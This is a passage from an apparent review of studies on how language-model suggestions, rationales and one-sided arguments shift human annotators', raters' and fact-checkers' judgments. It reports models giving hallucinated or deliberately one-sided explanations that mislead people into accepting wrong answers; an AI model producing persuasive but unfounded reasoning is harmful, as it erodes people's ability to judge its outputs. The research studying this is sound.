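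The F1 score combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model assigns. A label counts as correct if the majority of annotators chose it. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 comes entirely from the change in the human labels. When Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, made the suggestions, its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Someone who saw only the 0.79 would think that either model did this task well.

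The change also affects what a researcher would conclude about the people in the conversations. Basing decisions on data was the inner motive for vaccination that annotators found least often without suggestions, but it tied for second most common when they had the plain list. A health department might plan a different campaign because of that difference.

Researchers usually collect five judgments because the errors of separate people tend to cancel out, but a suggestion shown to all five pushes them the same way. Suppose each annotator independently chooses a given label 45% of the time, and a suggestion raises this to 70%. The chance that at least three of the five choose it then rises from about 41% to about 84%. This hypothetical shift is close to the observed shift in the majority, so individual annotators may have moved much less than the table suggests. The example matches the figures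 for all five annotators less closely, since some themes are more obvious than others. The shared suggestion also raises agreement among annotators, which researchers often read as a sign of reliable labels.

The assisted labels may have been better, since someone who has to keep 20 themes in mind will overlook some, and a list of suggestions is a useful reminder. Annotators with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the community, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others. They were no faster, taking 66 to 79 seconds per quote on the New York quotes with GPT-4's suggestions, compared with 54 without, although they also had to rate the suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to compare with, so their experiment shows that the suggestions changed the labels substantially, but not whether the changes were improvements.

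### Adding reasons to the label

Soon after ChatGPT's release, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) set out ways to divide relevance judgment between people and models, from fully manual to fully automatic. In one proposed arrangement, a model writes a relevance judgment and an explanation, and a person accepts or rejects it. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues were concerned that people might not recognise all of the model's biases. In a later viewpoint article, *Who determines what is relevant?* (2024), they added that models often state things so affirmatively that people struggle to detect the errors. If so, a rationale could make errors harder to detect than a bare label would, because it adds more confident sentences. Neither paper tested this on assessors.

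*Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) comes closer to a test. In the study, 20 people, most of them graduate students, wrote instructions for GPT-4o to label the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale. They looked at the resulting labels and revised their instructions, repeating this at least four times, to make the model follow their own idea of what counts as positive or negative. Some participants saw the model's explanations as well as its labels. At the end, each participant labelled 50 tweets by hand.

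Participants who had read explanations produced more similar hand labels. The average Cohen's kappa between participants, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.333 with explanations and 0.193 without. He et al. conclude that the explanations drew people towards the model's view, although the exercise was meant to bring the model closer to theirs. Participants with explanations also changed their labelling rules less between rounds. By the end, only 2 of these 8 participants had instructions that matched their own hand labels better than their first attempt had, compared with 7 of the 12 without explanations.

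The groups were small and no longer fully random, because He and colleagues counted two people who had turned off their explanations with the group that had none. The last comparison is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o's labels from the first instructions matched the participants' hand labels 59% of the time in the explanation group and 51% in the other. He and colleagues attribute this difference to chance, since people wrote their first instructions before reading any explanations. But participants made the hand labels afterwards. If the explanations had shifted their idea of a positive tweet towards the model's, even the first set of labels would have matched better, leaving less room for improvement. That would support the main conclusion and weaken the claim that explanations made people worse at writing instructions.

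Explanations had a larger effect in *Can LLMs Assist Annotators in Identifying Morality Frames?* (Islam and Goldwasser, 2025). For each of 150 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, GPT-4o identified the moral value the tweet appealed to, such as care, fairness or liberty, and who was doing good or harm to whom. Nine unpaid annotators then marked each answer as correct or incorrect. The majority approved 90.79% of the answers when they could read the model's explanations, compared with 64.81% when they could not. All nine said the explanations helped and made the task less taxing. Five rated the task "very hard" without the model's output and "easy" with it.

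Islam and Goldwasser report these percentages as the model's accuracy, but they measure how often annotators accepted its answers. The calculation did not use an independent set of correct answers, so the extra 26 points may include both good answers that the annotators had failed to understand and bad ones that they had rightly rejected. The form also made it easier to approve an answer, because a "yes" took one click, while a "no" required choosing another moral value and highlighting the people or groups involved.

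GPT-4o labelled the tweet "Pentagon to require COVID vaccine for all troops by Sept. 15" as an appeal to authority and explained that the Pentagon was ensuring safety protocols and protecting the troops' health. The tweet mentions neither. Islam and Goldwasser point out that it states a fact and makes no explicit moral judgment. The explanation is a hallucinated rationale in the sense of the first section. It is easy to miss because most readers would assume that a vaccine requirement is meant to protect health. To catch the error, they would have to notice that the moral reading came from the explanation and not from the tweet.

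Annotators in both studies had reasons to want explanations. One participant in He and colleagues' study said that explanations gave them ideas for better rules, and another wanted to know why the model had disagreed. Someone new to a complicated set of categories may learn them faster from worked examples, and a less tired annotator may read the next item more carefully. But annotators can feel helped by an explanation that is only persuasive, and neither study included deliberately wrong labels, which would have helped separate good explanations from persuasive ones.

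### Ways to keep an independent judgment

A model can reduce assessors' work without showing them its judgments. When GPT-4o removed the passages it labeled non-relevant from the TREC pools, assessors had about 40% fewer passages to grade, and they graded the rest without seeing the model's labels. However, assessors never see the relevant passages that the model wrongly removes. A project could limit this risk by mixing a random sample of the removed passages in with those sent to assessors.

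Where assessors do see a suggestion, they can record their own judgment first. Buçinca and colleagues found that a similar design reduced over-reliance, though people disliked it. The initial judgment is also needed to tell correction from deference. Judging first gives up any time saved by editing a suggestion, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators saved none. For people who write labelling instructions, He and colleagues recommend a less laborious version. The writers would label 50 to 100 items by hand at the start, and the software would then hide those labels and report only how well the model matches them. The writers could still change their minds about the categories, but they would have a fixed reference that the model hasn't influenced.

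An unassisted control sample requires less from each assessor. The project assigns a random part of the items to people who see no suggestions, then compares their agreement with the model to that of everyone else. Schroeder and colleagues used such a control group, and without it GPT-4's score of 0.79 would have looked like a fair result. The sample need not be huge, since with 400 independent judgments in each group, a 16-point gap like the one in the support task would be almost five times its standard error. However, judgments on the same topic aren't independent, so the items should come from many topics. A control sample shows how far suggestions have moved the labels, but experts are still needed to determine which labels are right. The control sample's labels are the safer standard for a model's reported score.

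Assessors can also give their own reasons. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) collected over 10,000 relevance judgments of web pages from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some workers gave only a grade, while others also had to paste in two or three supporting sentences from the page. Judgments from the second group agreed better with TREC's, even when McDonnell and colleagues ignored the excerpts. They had expected this, because finding a plausible excerpt for a random grade takes about as much effort as doing the task properly. Among workers who had completed at least 20 tasks, the requirement raised the average time per page only from 27 to 29 seconds.

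Pasting an excerpt directly addresses the careless reading that Thakur and colleagues found, because an assessor can't copy a sentence from the end of a passage without getting that far. It helps less when an assessor judges that a passage contains nothing useful, and it wouldn't expose a false connection. For example, an assessor who believed the gnat passage was about fleas could have pasted the sentence about living 7 to 10 days.

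McDonnell and colleagues got even better results when a second worker saw the first one's grade and excerpt and either confirmed or corrected the grade. This worked better than having everyone judge separately, with the same number of workers and at the same cost, so starting from someone else's answer can evidently improve judgments. Here the second worker could check the excerpt by finding it on the page, whereas GPT-4o's explanation of the Pentagon tweet included safety protocols that weren't in the tweet. A model could also pick out the excerpt and leave the verdict to the assessor, as in some fact-checking experiments.

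Each of these safeguards assumes that the people in the unassisted group work without a model. *Who determines what is relevant?* cites evidence from 2023 that a large proportion of crowdworkers already used language models to finish tasks faster. A worker who asks a chatbot for the grade, or for two sentences to paste in, brings an unrecorded model suggestion back into the control sample.

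## Common-sense plausibility ratings with arguments for and against

In the annotation studies, GPT-4o explained labels it had chosen itself, so good labels probably came with good reasons more often than bad labels did. Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2025) removed that link in *Everything is Plausible* by having GPT-4o argue both for and against the same answers, whatever their merit. The questions need only common sense. One is where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer is "bedroom". GPT-4o argued for this answer by saying that a bedroom is private and quiet and that the person could use a radio or a smartphone there. It argued against it by saying that people in many households share their bedrooms and that the person might not have a radio in theirs.

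Neither argument adds any evidence. The second mentions shared bedrooms but gives no reason to think that this person has one, and readers already know what bedrooms are like. Unlike the axon passage, these questions leave no missing fact for a rationale to supply. Some average ratings still moved by more than a full point on a five-point scale, which suggests that rationales don't work only by filling gaps in knowledge.

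Palta and colleagues took 100 questions from two benchmarks (sets of test questions for language models). Social IQA describes a social situation and asks about someone in it, while CommonsenseQA covers general everyday knowledge. For each question, they used the gold label, which is the answer the benchmark records as correct, and one randomly chosen wrong answer. A wrong answer is usually just less likely than the gold label, and the rating scale reflects this, with 1 as "impossible", 2 "technically possible", 3 "plausible", 4 "likely" and 5 "very likely".

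In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, which appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, GPT-4o wrote each argument in at most two sentences. The researchers told it to defend its side "no matter what" and to be as creative as necessary. Five people then rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it, and five with both, which produced 3,000 new ratings. For comparison, the researchers reused argument-free ratings from *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024).

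### How far the ratings moved

The table gives the mean ratings, with the change from the earlier ratings in brackets. The first row is calculated from the means and changes in the other rows. The gap is the mean for right answers minus the mean for wrong answers.

| | Social IQA: right | Social IQA: wrong | Gap | CommonsenseQA: right | CommonsenseQA: wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
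| Argument for | 3.84 (−0.26) | 2.81 (+0.47) | 1.03 | 3.91 (−0.44) | 2.86 (+0.45) | 1.05 |
| Argument against | 2.72 (−1.39) | 1.85 (−0.49) | 0.87 | 3.28 (−1.08) | 1.96 (−0.45) | 1.32 |
| Both arguments | 3.36 (−0.75) | 2.39 (+0.05) | 0.97 | 3.70 (−0.65) | 2.24 (−0.17) | 1.46 |

Arguments against an answer lowered its rating whether it was right or wrong. Arguments for an answer raised its rating if it was wrong but, surprisingly, lowered it if it was right. Ratings given with both arguments were roughly halfway between those given with only the argument for and those given with only the argument against. Palta and colleagues summarise the effect of showing both arguments as lower ratings for right answers and higher ratings for wrong ones, but people's ratings of wrong answers barely rose on Social IQA and fell on CommonsenseQA.

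In every condition, the gap between ratings of the benchmark's right and wrong answers was smaller among people who read these texts than among people who read none. The gap ignores how widely the ratings spread, so it is not d', but its narrowing suggests a loss of discrimination more than a general shift towards acceptance.

Palta and colleagues used a chi-squared test for each benchmark and condition to check whether the distribution of ratings had changed. Five of the six p-values are about 0.001 or lower. The sixth, for arguments in favour on Social IQA, is 0.069, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Each test appears to pool right and wrong answers. With arguments in favour, ratings fell for right answers and rose for wrong ones, so the pooled mean rose by only 0.10 on Social IQA and not at all on CommonsenseQA. The significant result on CommonsenseQA therefore reflects a change in the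 shape of the distribution and does not support the general claim that arguments for an answer raise its rating. None of the six tests measures the fall for right answers separately.

### Why an argument in favour might lower a rating

Palta and colleagues suggest that the arguments made the right answers seem less plausible than they were. A reader who already thinks an answer is very likely may take an argument that it is plausible to mean that it is no more than plausible. Similarly, a listener who hears a careful argument that a bedroom is private may wonder why the point needed arguing.

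*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* provides some support from psychology. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) had 723 people judge whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant who wanted them to say "longer" (or, for other participants, "shorter") could reveal one stick. About two-thirds of participants expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these people saw a stick that only weakly supported the contestant's case, their average belief in it fell to 34.7, where 50 was neutral. The others averaged 50.1, so weak support backfired only among people who expected the strongest evidence. Palta and colleagues called the text an "explanation" on their form and did not ask raters whether they took it for advocacy.

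The wording of the scale suggests a simpler version of the same idea. GPT-4o was told to argue that each answer was "plausible", which is the scale's label for a 3. Taken literally, such an argument supports a rating of 3, which is lower than the right answers' usual rating and higher than the wrong answers'. That would explain why ratings of right answers fell and ratings of wrong answers rose. For example, one argument began by calling "music room" plausible as the place where a teacher plays the piano to students, and the average rating of that right answer fell by a full point. An easy test would be to ask GPT-4o to argue that answers are "very likely".

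Some of the fall could also come from the reused ratings. The earlier raters had approval rates of at least 95% on the recruitment site, while the new raters needed at least 99%. If the new raters were stricter, arguments in favour may not have lowered the ratings of right answers at all, and their effect on wrong answers was even larger than it looks. Chance could also have contributed. Palta and colleagues' 2024 study covered 125 questions from each benchmark, and its right answers averaged 3.86 on Social IQA and 4.23 on CommonsenseQA. The 50 questions reused from each had higher averages, 4.10 and 4.35. If luck in the earlier ratings explained the whole difference, we would expect new raters to give about 3.86 and 4.23 without any argument, and the falls would shrink from 0.26 to 0.02 and from 0.44 to 0.32. Most of the fall on CommonsenseQA would therefore remain even under this assumption,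 which is extreme because some of the 50 questions were probably just easier. The fall on Social IQA is still in doubt.

The limits of the scale explain less. A right answer that starts at 4.35 has little room to rise, but that doesn't explain why arguments in favour lowered its rating. The bottom of the scale may help explain why arguments against wrong answers had a smaller effect than arguments against right ones. A general reluctance to use the ends of the scale would lower the ratings of right answers and raise those of wrong ones, as the arguments in favour did. But arguments against wrong answers moved their ratings further from the middle, so this reluctance can't be the whole explanation either.

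A regression in the paper seems at first to contradict the fall. It predicts the change in an answer's rating from its earlier rating and the type of argument, and for right answers the coefficient for an argument in favour is positive, at 0.24 on both benchmarks. This is the predicted change for a right answer that earlier raters had given exactly 3. The coefficient for the earlier rating is about −0.46 per point above 3 on Social IQA and −0.51 on CommonsenseQA. For a right answer that started at 5, the predicted changes are therefore about −0.67 and −0.77:

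$$0.24 - 0.46 \times 2 \approx -0.67, \qquad 0.24 - 0.51 \times 2 \approx -0.77$$

With supporting arguments, the ratings of right answers rose if they started below about 3.5 (calculated from the unrounded coefficients) and fell if they started higher. Palta and colleagues call this anchoring, but the raters who read the arguments had not given the earlier ratings and did not see them. Noise would produce a similar pattern, because an answer whose first five raters happened to be generous will tend to get a lower average from the next five.

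Ratings from a new group of people who saw no arguments would settle much of this. Comparisons between the new conditions don't depend on the old ratings. Right answers scored 1.12 points higher on Social IQA, and 0.63 higher on CommonsenseQA, with the argument for them than with the argument against. Wrong answers scored 0.96 and 0.90 higher, respectively. The evidence that the side GPT-4o argued affected people's ratings is much stronger than the evidence that ratings of right answers fell.

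### Language models reading the same arguments

Palta and colleagues gave the same task to 17 language models, eight of them from OpenAI. The table shows each model group's average change from its own ratings without arguments.

| | For: right | For: wrong | Against: right | Against: wrong | Both: right | Both: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Social IQA | +0.26 | +0.88 | −1.70 | −0.74 | −0.60 | +0.16 |
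| Other models, Social IQA | +0.42 | +0.82 | −1.09 | −0.45 | −0.32 | +0.22 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | +0.25 | +1.03 | −1.74 | −0.76 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| Other models, CommonsenseQA | +0.31 | +0.92 | −1.21 | −0.47 | −0.36 | +0.30 |

Arguments in favour raised the models' ratings of wrong answers about twice as much as people's. They also raised the models' ratings of right answers, while people's fell. The models were given the same scale and arguments, which counts somewhat against the wording explanation, though models may read "plausible" less literally than people do. Perhaps people infer something from the fact that somebody is arguing with them. But part of the contrast could come from the baselines alone, because the human baseline was reused, while the same models gave ratings both with and without arguments.

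OpenAI's models reacted more strongly to arguments against an answer than the other models did. Palta and colleagues suspect that these models favour text by GPT-4o, which is also made by OpenAI. But the other group included several small models, so the difference could also be due to model size.

All 17 models are old, but newer ones have a similar weakness. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 14 models accept or reject answers to questions about images. When a plain explanation argued for the answer, the models rejected on average 29.7% of wrong answers, down from 42.4%, and 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%. The criterion *c* fell by 0.39 and average d' did not clearly change, much as with rationale A in the first section. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques were no more effective than plain explanations.

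The explanations' content evidently mattered, because generic text shaped like an explanation made the models slightly more likely to reject answers. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although explanations made Luna more accepting on a second dataset.

### A reasonable update or a mistake

A change in rating is not necessarily an error. In a study of false explanations for news headlines, a reader who moves towards the explanation is moving away from a known fact. Here the argument may bring up a real possibility that the reader had overlooked. Suppose that a reader rates how probable it is that someone would choose the bedroom for private listening. If *s* is the chance that the bedroom is shared, *u* the probability of choosing an unshared one and *v* the probability of choosing a shared one, the overall probability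 is

$$P = (1 - s)\,u + s\,v$$

As an invented example, let *u* be 0.9, *v* 0.3 and *s* 0.2. A reader who forgot about shared bedrooms would answer 0.9, and should come down to 0.78 after reading the argument against. A reader who takes the mention of shared bedrooms as a sign that this bedroom is probably shared, and so puts *s* at 0.8, would come down to 0.42. This is a mistake because GPT-4o would have produced an argument against any answer.

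In Palta and colleagues' design, both appear as a lower rating. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to know which circumstances the rater had already considered and how much each should count. Before showing the argument, they could ask raters to list what might make an answer more or less likely, then check whether the argument added anything to the list. They could also ask raters afterwards how likely it is that the bedroom is shared.

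Some arguments give little good reason to change a rating. One question describes Riley using a blanket to keep warm and asks what Riley needs to do beforehand. The right answer is to get a blanket from the closet. GPT-4o objected that Riley already has the blanket, which is true while Riley is using it but not before that. The average rating fell by 3.2 points. Another argument was for "reload his things" as what Quinn would do after moving house. People's ratings fell by 1.2 points, while those of both groups of models rose by a point. The people seem to have noticed that the argument was strained.

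The differences between conditions show that the ratings depended on which side readers saw. Someone who had thought of every relevant circumstance should give the same rating with either argument. Individual readers may still have reasoned well, because a person who updates sensibly on one side's considerations still lacks the other side's. Supplying both sides should help, but it can't show which ratings are correct, whereas two-sided explanations of exam answers can be scored against a known solution.

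Raters may also have responded to which side the explanation took rather than to its reasons. Instructions on the form were to take the explanation "into consideration", so some of the shift may reflect compliance, and no group saw a verdict without reasons, such as "this answer is implausible". Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested advice with and without an argument in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. They asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% approved of pushing if it advised pushing and 27% if it advised against. Without an argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, not significantly different. People may be more willing to accept any advice on a moral dilemma, which is harder than a question about bedrooms. Still, given this result,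 the whole shift in plausibility ratings can't safely be attributed to GPT-4o's reasons.

### Gold labels collected with rationales in view

The original gold labels came from people who saw no language-model rationales. For Social IQA, five annotators voted, and for CommonsenseQA, a second annotator approved the first one's answer. But when Palta and colleagues had people rate each answer separately in 2024, the top-rated answer differed from the gold label on 22.4% of the questions in each benchmark. Annotators also agreed less on the best answer when the top two had similar ratings.

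The top-rated answer led the runner-up by an average of 1.10 points on both benchmarks. An argument against a right answer lowered its rating by 1.39 or 1.08 points, about as much as that lead. If annotators for a new benchmark saw a model's objection to one option and no arguments about the others, the objection could change the gold label on many questions. Showing arguments for every option would be fairer, but it would also bring the options' ratings closer together, and labels are less reliable when ratings are close. Two-sided texts have the same drawback because they cut the gap between right and wrong answers by about 45% on Social IQA and 25% on CommonsenseQA.

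Such labels would also distort comparisons between models. Arguments for wrong answers moved people and models in the same direction. If a persuasive argument turned a wrong answer into the gold label, models swayed by the same argument would tend to score higher, and a model that kept the more sensible answer would be marked wrong. As in other annotation work, the remedy is to collect the label before annotators see any rationale.

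## Fact-checking with explanations or with evidence

A factual claim usually has a source that can be looked up, unlike a commonsense judgment such as whether a person without a car would listen to the radio in a bedroom. A fact-checker can therefore read a model's reasons, the material behind them, or both. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared these options in an experiment with 80 crowdworkers.

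### Claims checked with ChatGPT's help

The 200 claims came from a dataset that people had written from Wikipedia to fool others. Half were true and half false, and checking each one took at least two sentences from Wikipedia. Each participant judged 20 claims. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia, about 1,900 words per claim. The other groups read a short one-sided explanation by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, a two-sided explanation, or both the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation. ChatGPT worked from the same ten paragraphs, and its verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

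| What participants saw | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Two-sided explanation | about 69% | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

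The two approximate figures are weighted averages of the next two columns. The values of d' and c are also calculated. For these, any judgment that matches ChatGPT's ordinary verdict counts as acceptance, even in groups that did not see that verdict.

Participants were almost equally accurate overall with explanations and with paragraphs of evidence, but they took 1.0 minute per claim with explanations and 2.5 with paragraphs. When the explanation was wrong, they judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who had no help. The wrong explanations were ordinary mistakes by ChatGPT, unlike the intentionally false ones that other researchers have tested on news headlines. Participants who read explanations were also less accurate overall than ChatGPT was on its own.

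The overall comparison depends heavily on how often the model is right. If *m* is the share of claims on which it is right, and the accuracy rates in the table stay the same, explanations produce better labels than paragraphs when

$$0.87m + 0.35(1-m) > 0.79m + 0.54(1-m), \quad \text{that is, when } m > 0.70.$$

A more accurate model would make explanations look better even if readers caught no more of its mistakes, as in the example with invented figures in the first section.

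Explanations seem to have improved discrimination compared with the claim alone, so they were more than a general signal of competence. They also made people much more willing to accept ChatGPT's verdict. The differences in d' between the four groups with help are too small to interpret, because each group made only about 70 judgments on claims that ChatGPT got wrong. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without reasons, so some of the over-reliance may come from the verdict alone. In annotation work, a label without reasons can shift people's judgments.

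Participants often wrote that an explanation had convinced them, especially if it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason, in 41% of cases, was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called it false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, although the claim was true. Its explanation said that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx, so a reader could catch the error without any other source.

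The two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance, but people did worse on the claims that ChatGPT had got right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting text repeated "third" and the refuting text gave "fifth", so a reader without the source could only choose the text that sounded better. In 42% of their accounts of these judgments, participants described comparing how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, both explanations gave the same answer even though ChatGPT had instructions to argue for opposite ones, and this agreement was a useful clue.

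Si and colleagues say in their introduction that adding the paragraphs to the explanation also significantly reduced over-reliance. However, the increase from 35% to 43% has a p-value of 0.15. The group that saw both the paragraphs and the explanation had the highest overall accuracy. With 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### The parts of a model's fact-check

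ChatGPT's explanations combined a verdict, an argument and selected facts. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated these parts in experiments at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given users in late 2023 and early 2024. In a representative example, the rater has to check the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae," which refers to phosphorus and nitrogen in an answer about green lakes. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the correct answer.

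The researchers recruited participants through the site Prolific and selected them for general competence, not for skill at fact-checking. Participants could research each sentence online, so even the group without AI help had access to evidence.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained on human-written fact-checks. It first split a sentence into separate factual claims and searched the web for evidence on each. It then selected verbatim quotations from the results, explained how they related to each claim, and gave a verdict on the claims and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors. They used the majority verdict as the assistant's answer and the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. Its accuracy was generally higher when its confidence was higher.

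On all 1,918 sentences, the assistant was right 87.7% of the time and an individual rater without help 75.1%. The main comparison used only the 280 sentences on which the assistant's confidence was 62% or less. It was right on just 60.5% of these, fewer than the people were, so this was a hard test of whether it could still help them. Ten separate groups of about 72 people each saw different parts of its output:

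| Help from the assistant | Accuracy, all 280 sentences | Accuracy where the assistant was right | Accuracy where the assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The above with reasoning | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| The above with reasoning and confidence | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
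| Verdict only | no clear change | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear change | higher | lower, about 53% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | lower, about 45% |
| Everything, including confidence | no clear change | 84% | lower, about 46% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

"Higher" and "lower" indicate statistically significant differences from the group without help. The approximate percentages are calculated from other numbers in the paper. The paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 67.3% in the text and 69.3% in a figure caption, but the split between right and wrong verdicts fits 67.3%.

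With search results and quotations, people did better when the assistant was right and no worse when it was wrong. With reasoning and verdicts added, they gained more when it was right but lost about 16 points when it was wrong, although the screen displayed warnings in several places that the assistant could mislead them. The d' calculated from these rates is 0.85 without help, 1.18 with quotations, and 0.95 with quotations, reasoning and verdicts. The criterion *c* is −0.14, −0.23 and −0.60 in the same order. Quotations mostly helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, while the fuller output mostly made them more inclined to accept verdicts, much like rationales B and A, respectively, in the first section.

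Jain and colleagues conclude that quotations were the only form of help that was useful when the assistant was right and harmless when it was wrong. This is stronger than their tests allow. A verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, also helped when the assistant was right and did no statistically significant harm when it was wrong. Accuracy did drop with these forms when the assistant was wrong, and one of the drops just missed significance. But the result for quotations is uncertain too, because it comes from fewer than 500 ratings per group, and a loss of three or four points is still possible. The overall advantage of quotations (p = 0.023) is also the best of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and the researchers don't report a correction for multiple comparisons. The best-supported finding is that people over-relied on a verdict when reasons or a confidence score came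 with it. The evidence that reasoning alone causes over-reliance is weaker.

Some participants could double their hourly pay by judging at least 80% of sentences correctly. Among them, those who saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were still much less accurate on its errors than those who had no help. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze study, by contrast, a larger reward reduced over-reliance. One possible reason is that people could spot a wrong path through a maze just by following it carefully, whereas checking a sentence may also require finding and judging sources.

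Practice mattered more. In a later round, the same pool of raters had more experience and judged 74.1% of the 280 sentences correctly without help. Quotations no longer made a clear difference, and the full output with confidence scores reduced accuracy to 70.0%. Experienced fact-checkers may therefore gain little from a format that helped beginners.

### Sending uncertain items to people

The same confidence scores can decide which items people see at all. Jain and colleagues accepted the assistant's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several human raters. This kind of routing only helps if people are more accurate than the model on the items they receive. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, the majority vote of raters without help was right 71.3% of the time, compared with the assistant's 60.5%. The gain across the whole set was

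$$\frac{280}{1918}\,(0.713 - 0.605) \approx 0.016,$$

which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When new ratings came from people who had seen search results and quotations, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and the combined accuracy was 91.3%.

The last two points may come more from practice than from quotations, because all raters from earlier rounds could join this one. In the later round with experienced raters, routing reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. Those figures are based on fewer ratings per sentence, so they are not fully comparable with the 91.3%. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

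Routing also leaves many errors unchecked. Of the assistant's roughly 236 errors, about 111 were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125 or so, more than half, were in sentences it was confident about, where it was wrong about 8% of the time. A project would need to check a random sample of the confident verdicts to find out how many are wrong, as it would with passages that a model removes before assessors see them.

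### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested links to web pages instead of passages on the screen. In an experiment they registered in advance, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. It was right on half of them. Some of its responses had an explanation, some had three links, some had both and some had neither. GPT-4o, through ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, supplied the material. Each combination of features has 308 judgments for right answers and 308 for wrong ones:

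| Theta's response | People who agreed with right answers | People who agreed with wrong answers | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The calculated d' is negative in the first two rows because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

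Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by almost 5. In the regression, an explanation without links raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by a factor of about 1.8. People rated the justification in a response without links at 5.52 out of 7 when it supported a right answer and 5.51 when it supported a wrong one, so they evidently couldn't tell whether an answer was right from how good its justification seemed.

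Links without an explanation increased agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant. The increase in d' from −0.33 to 0.15 is about three times its standard error, while the increase with explanations is small and could be noise.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it didn't. The contradictions arose naturally and in only three questions, which may also have differed from the others in other ways. But the result fits Si and colleagues' finding that participants without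 the paragraphs caught errors mainly through contradictions. If a newer model contradicts itself less often but still makes factual mistakes, readers lose one of the few clues to those mistakes in the explanation itself.

### What readers can compare

Evidence helps because a reader can compare it with the claim. A passage that says Torre ranks fifth directly refutes the claim that he ranks third. An explanation gives the reader only the result of the model's comparison. If the model misread the passage and its explanation ranks Torre third, the reader has nothing on the screen to correct it with. This is Fok and Weld's argument about verifiability, applied to factual claims.

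In all three experiments, people did worse on the model's errors when an explanation accompanied the evidence:

| Study | Accuracy on the model's errors, evidence only | Accuracy on the model's errors, evidence and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 54% | 43% |
| Jain and colleagues | 64% | about 45% |
| Kim and colleagues | 32% | 23% |

In the first two studies, the explanation came with the model's verdict, so the verdict may have caused much of the drop. Kim and colleagues' participants saw Theta's answer whether or not they saw an explanation, so their result is better evidence against the explanation itself.

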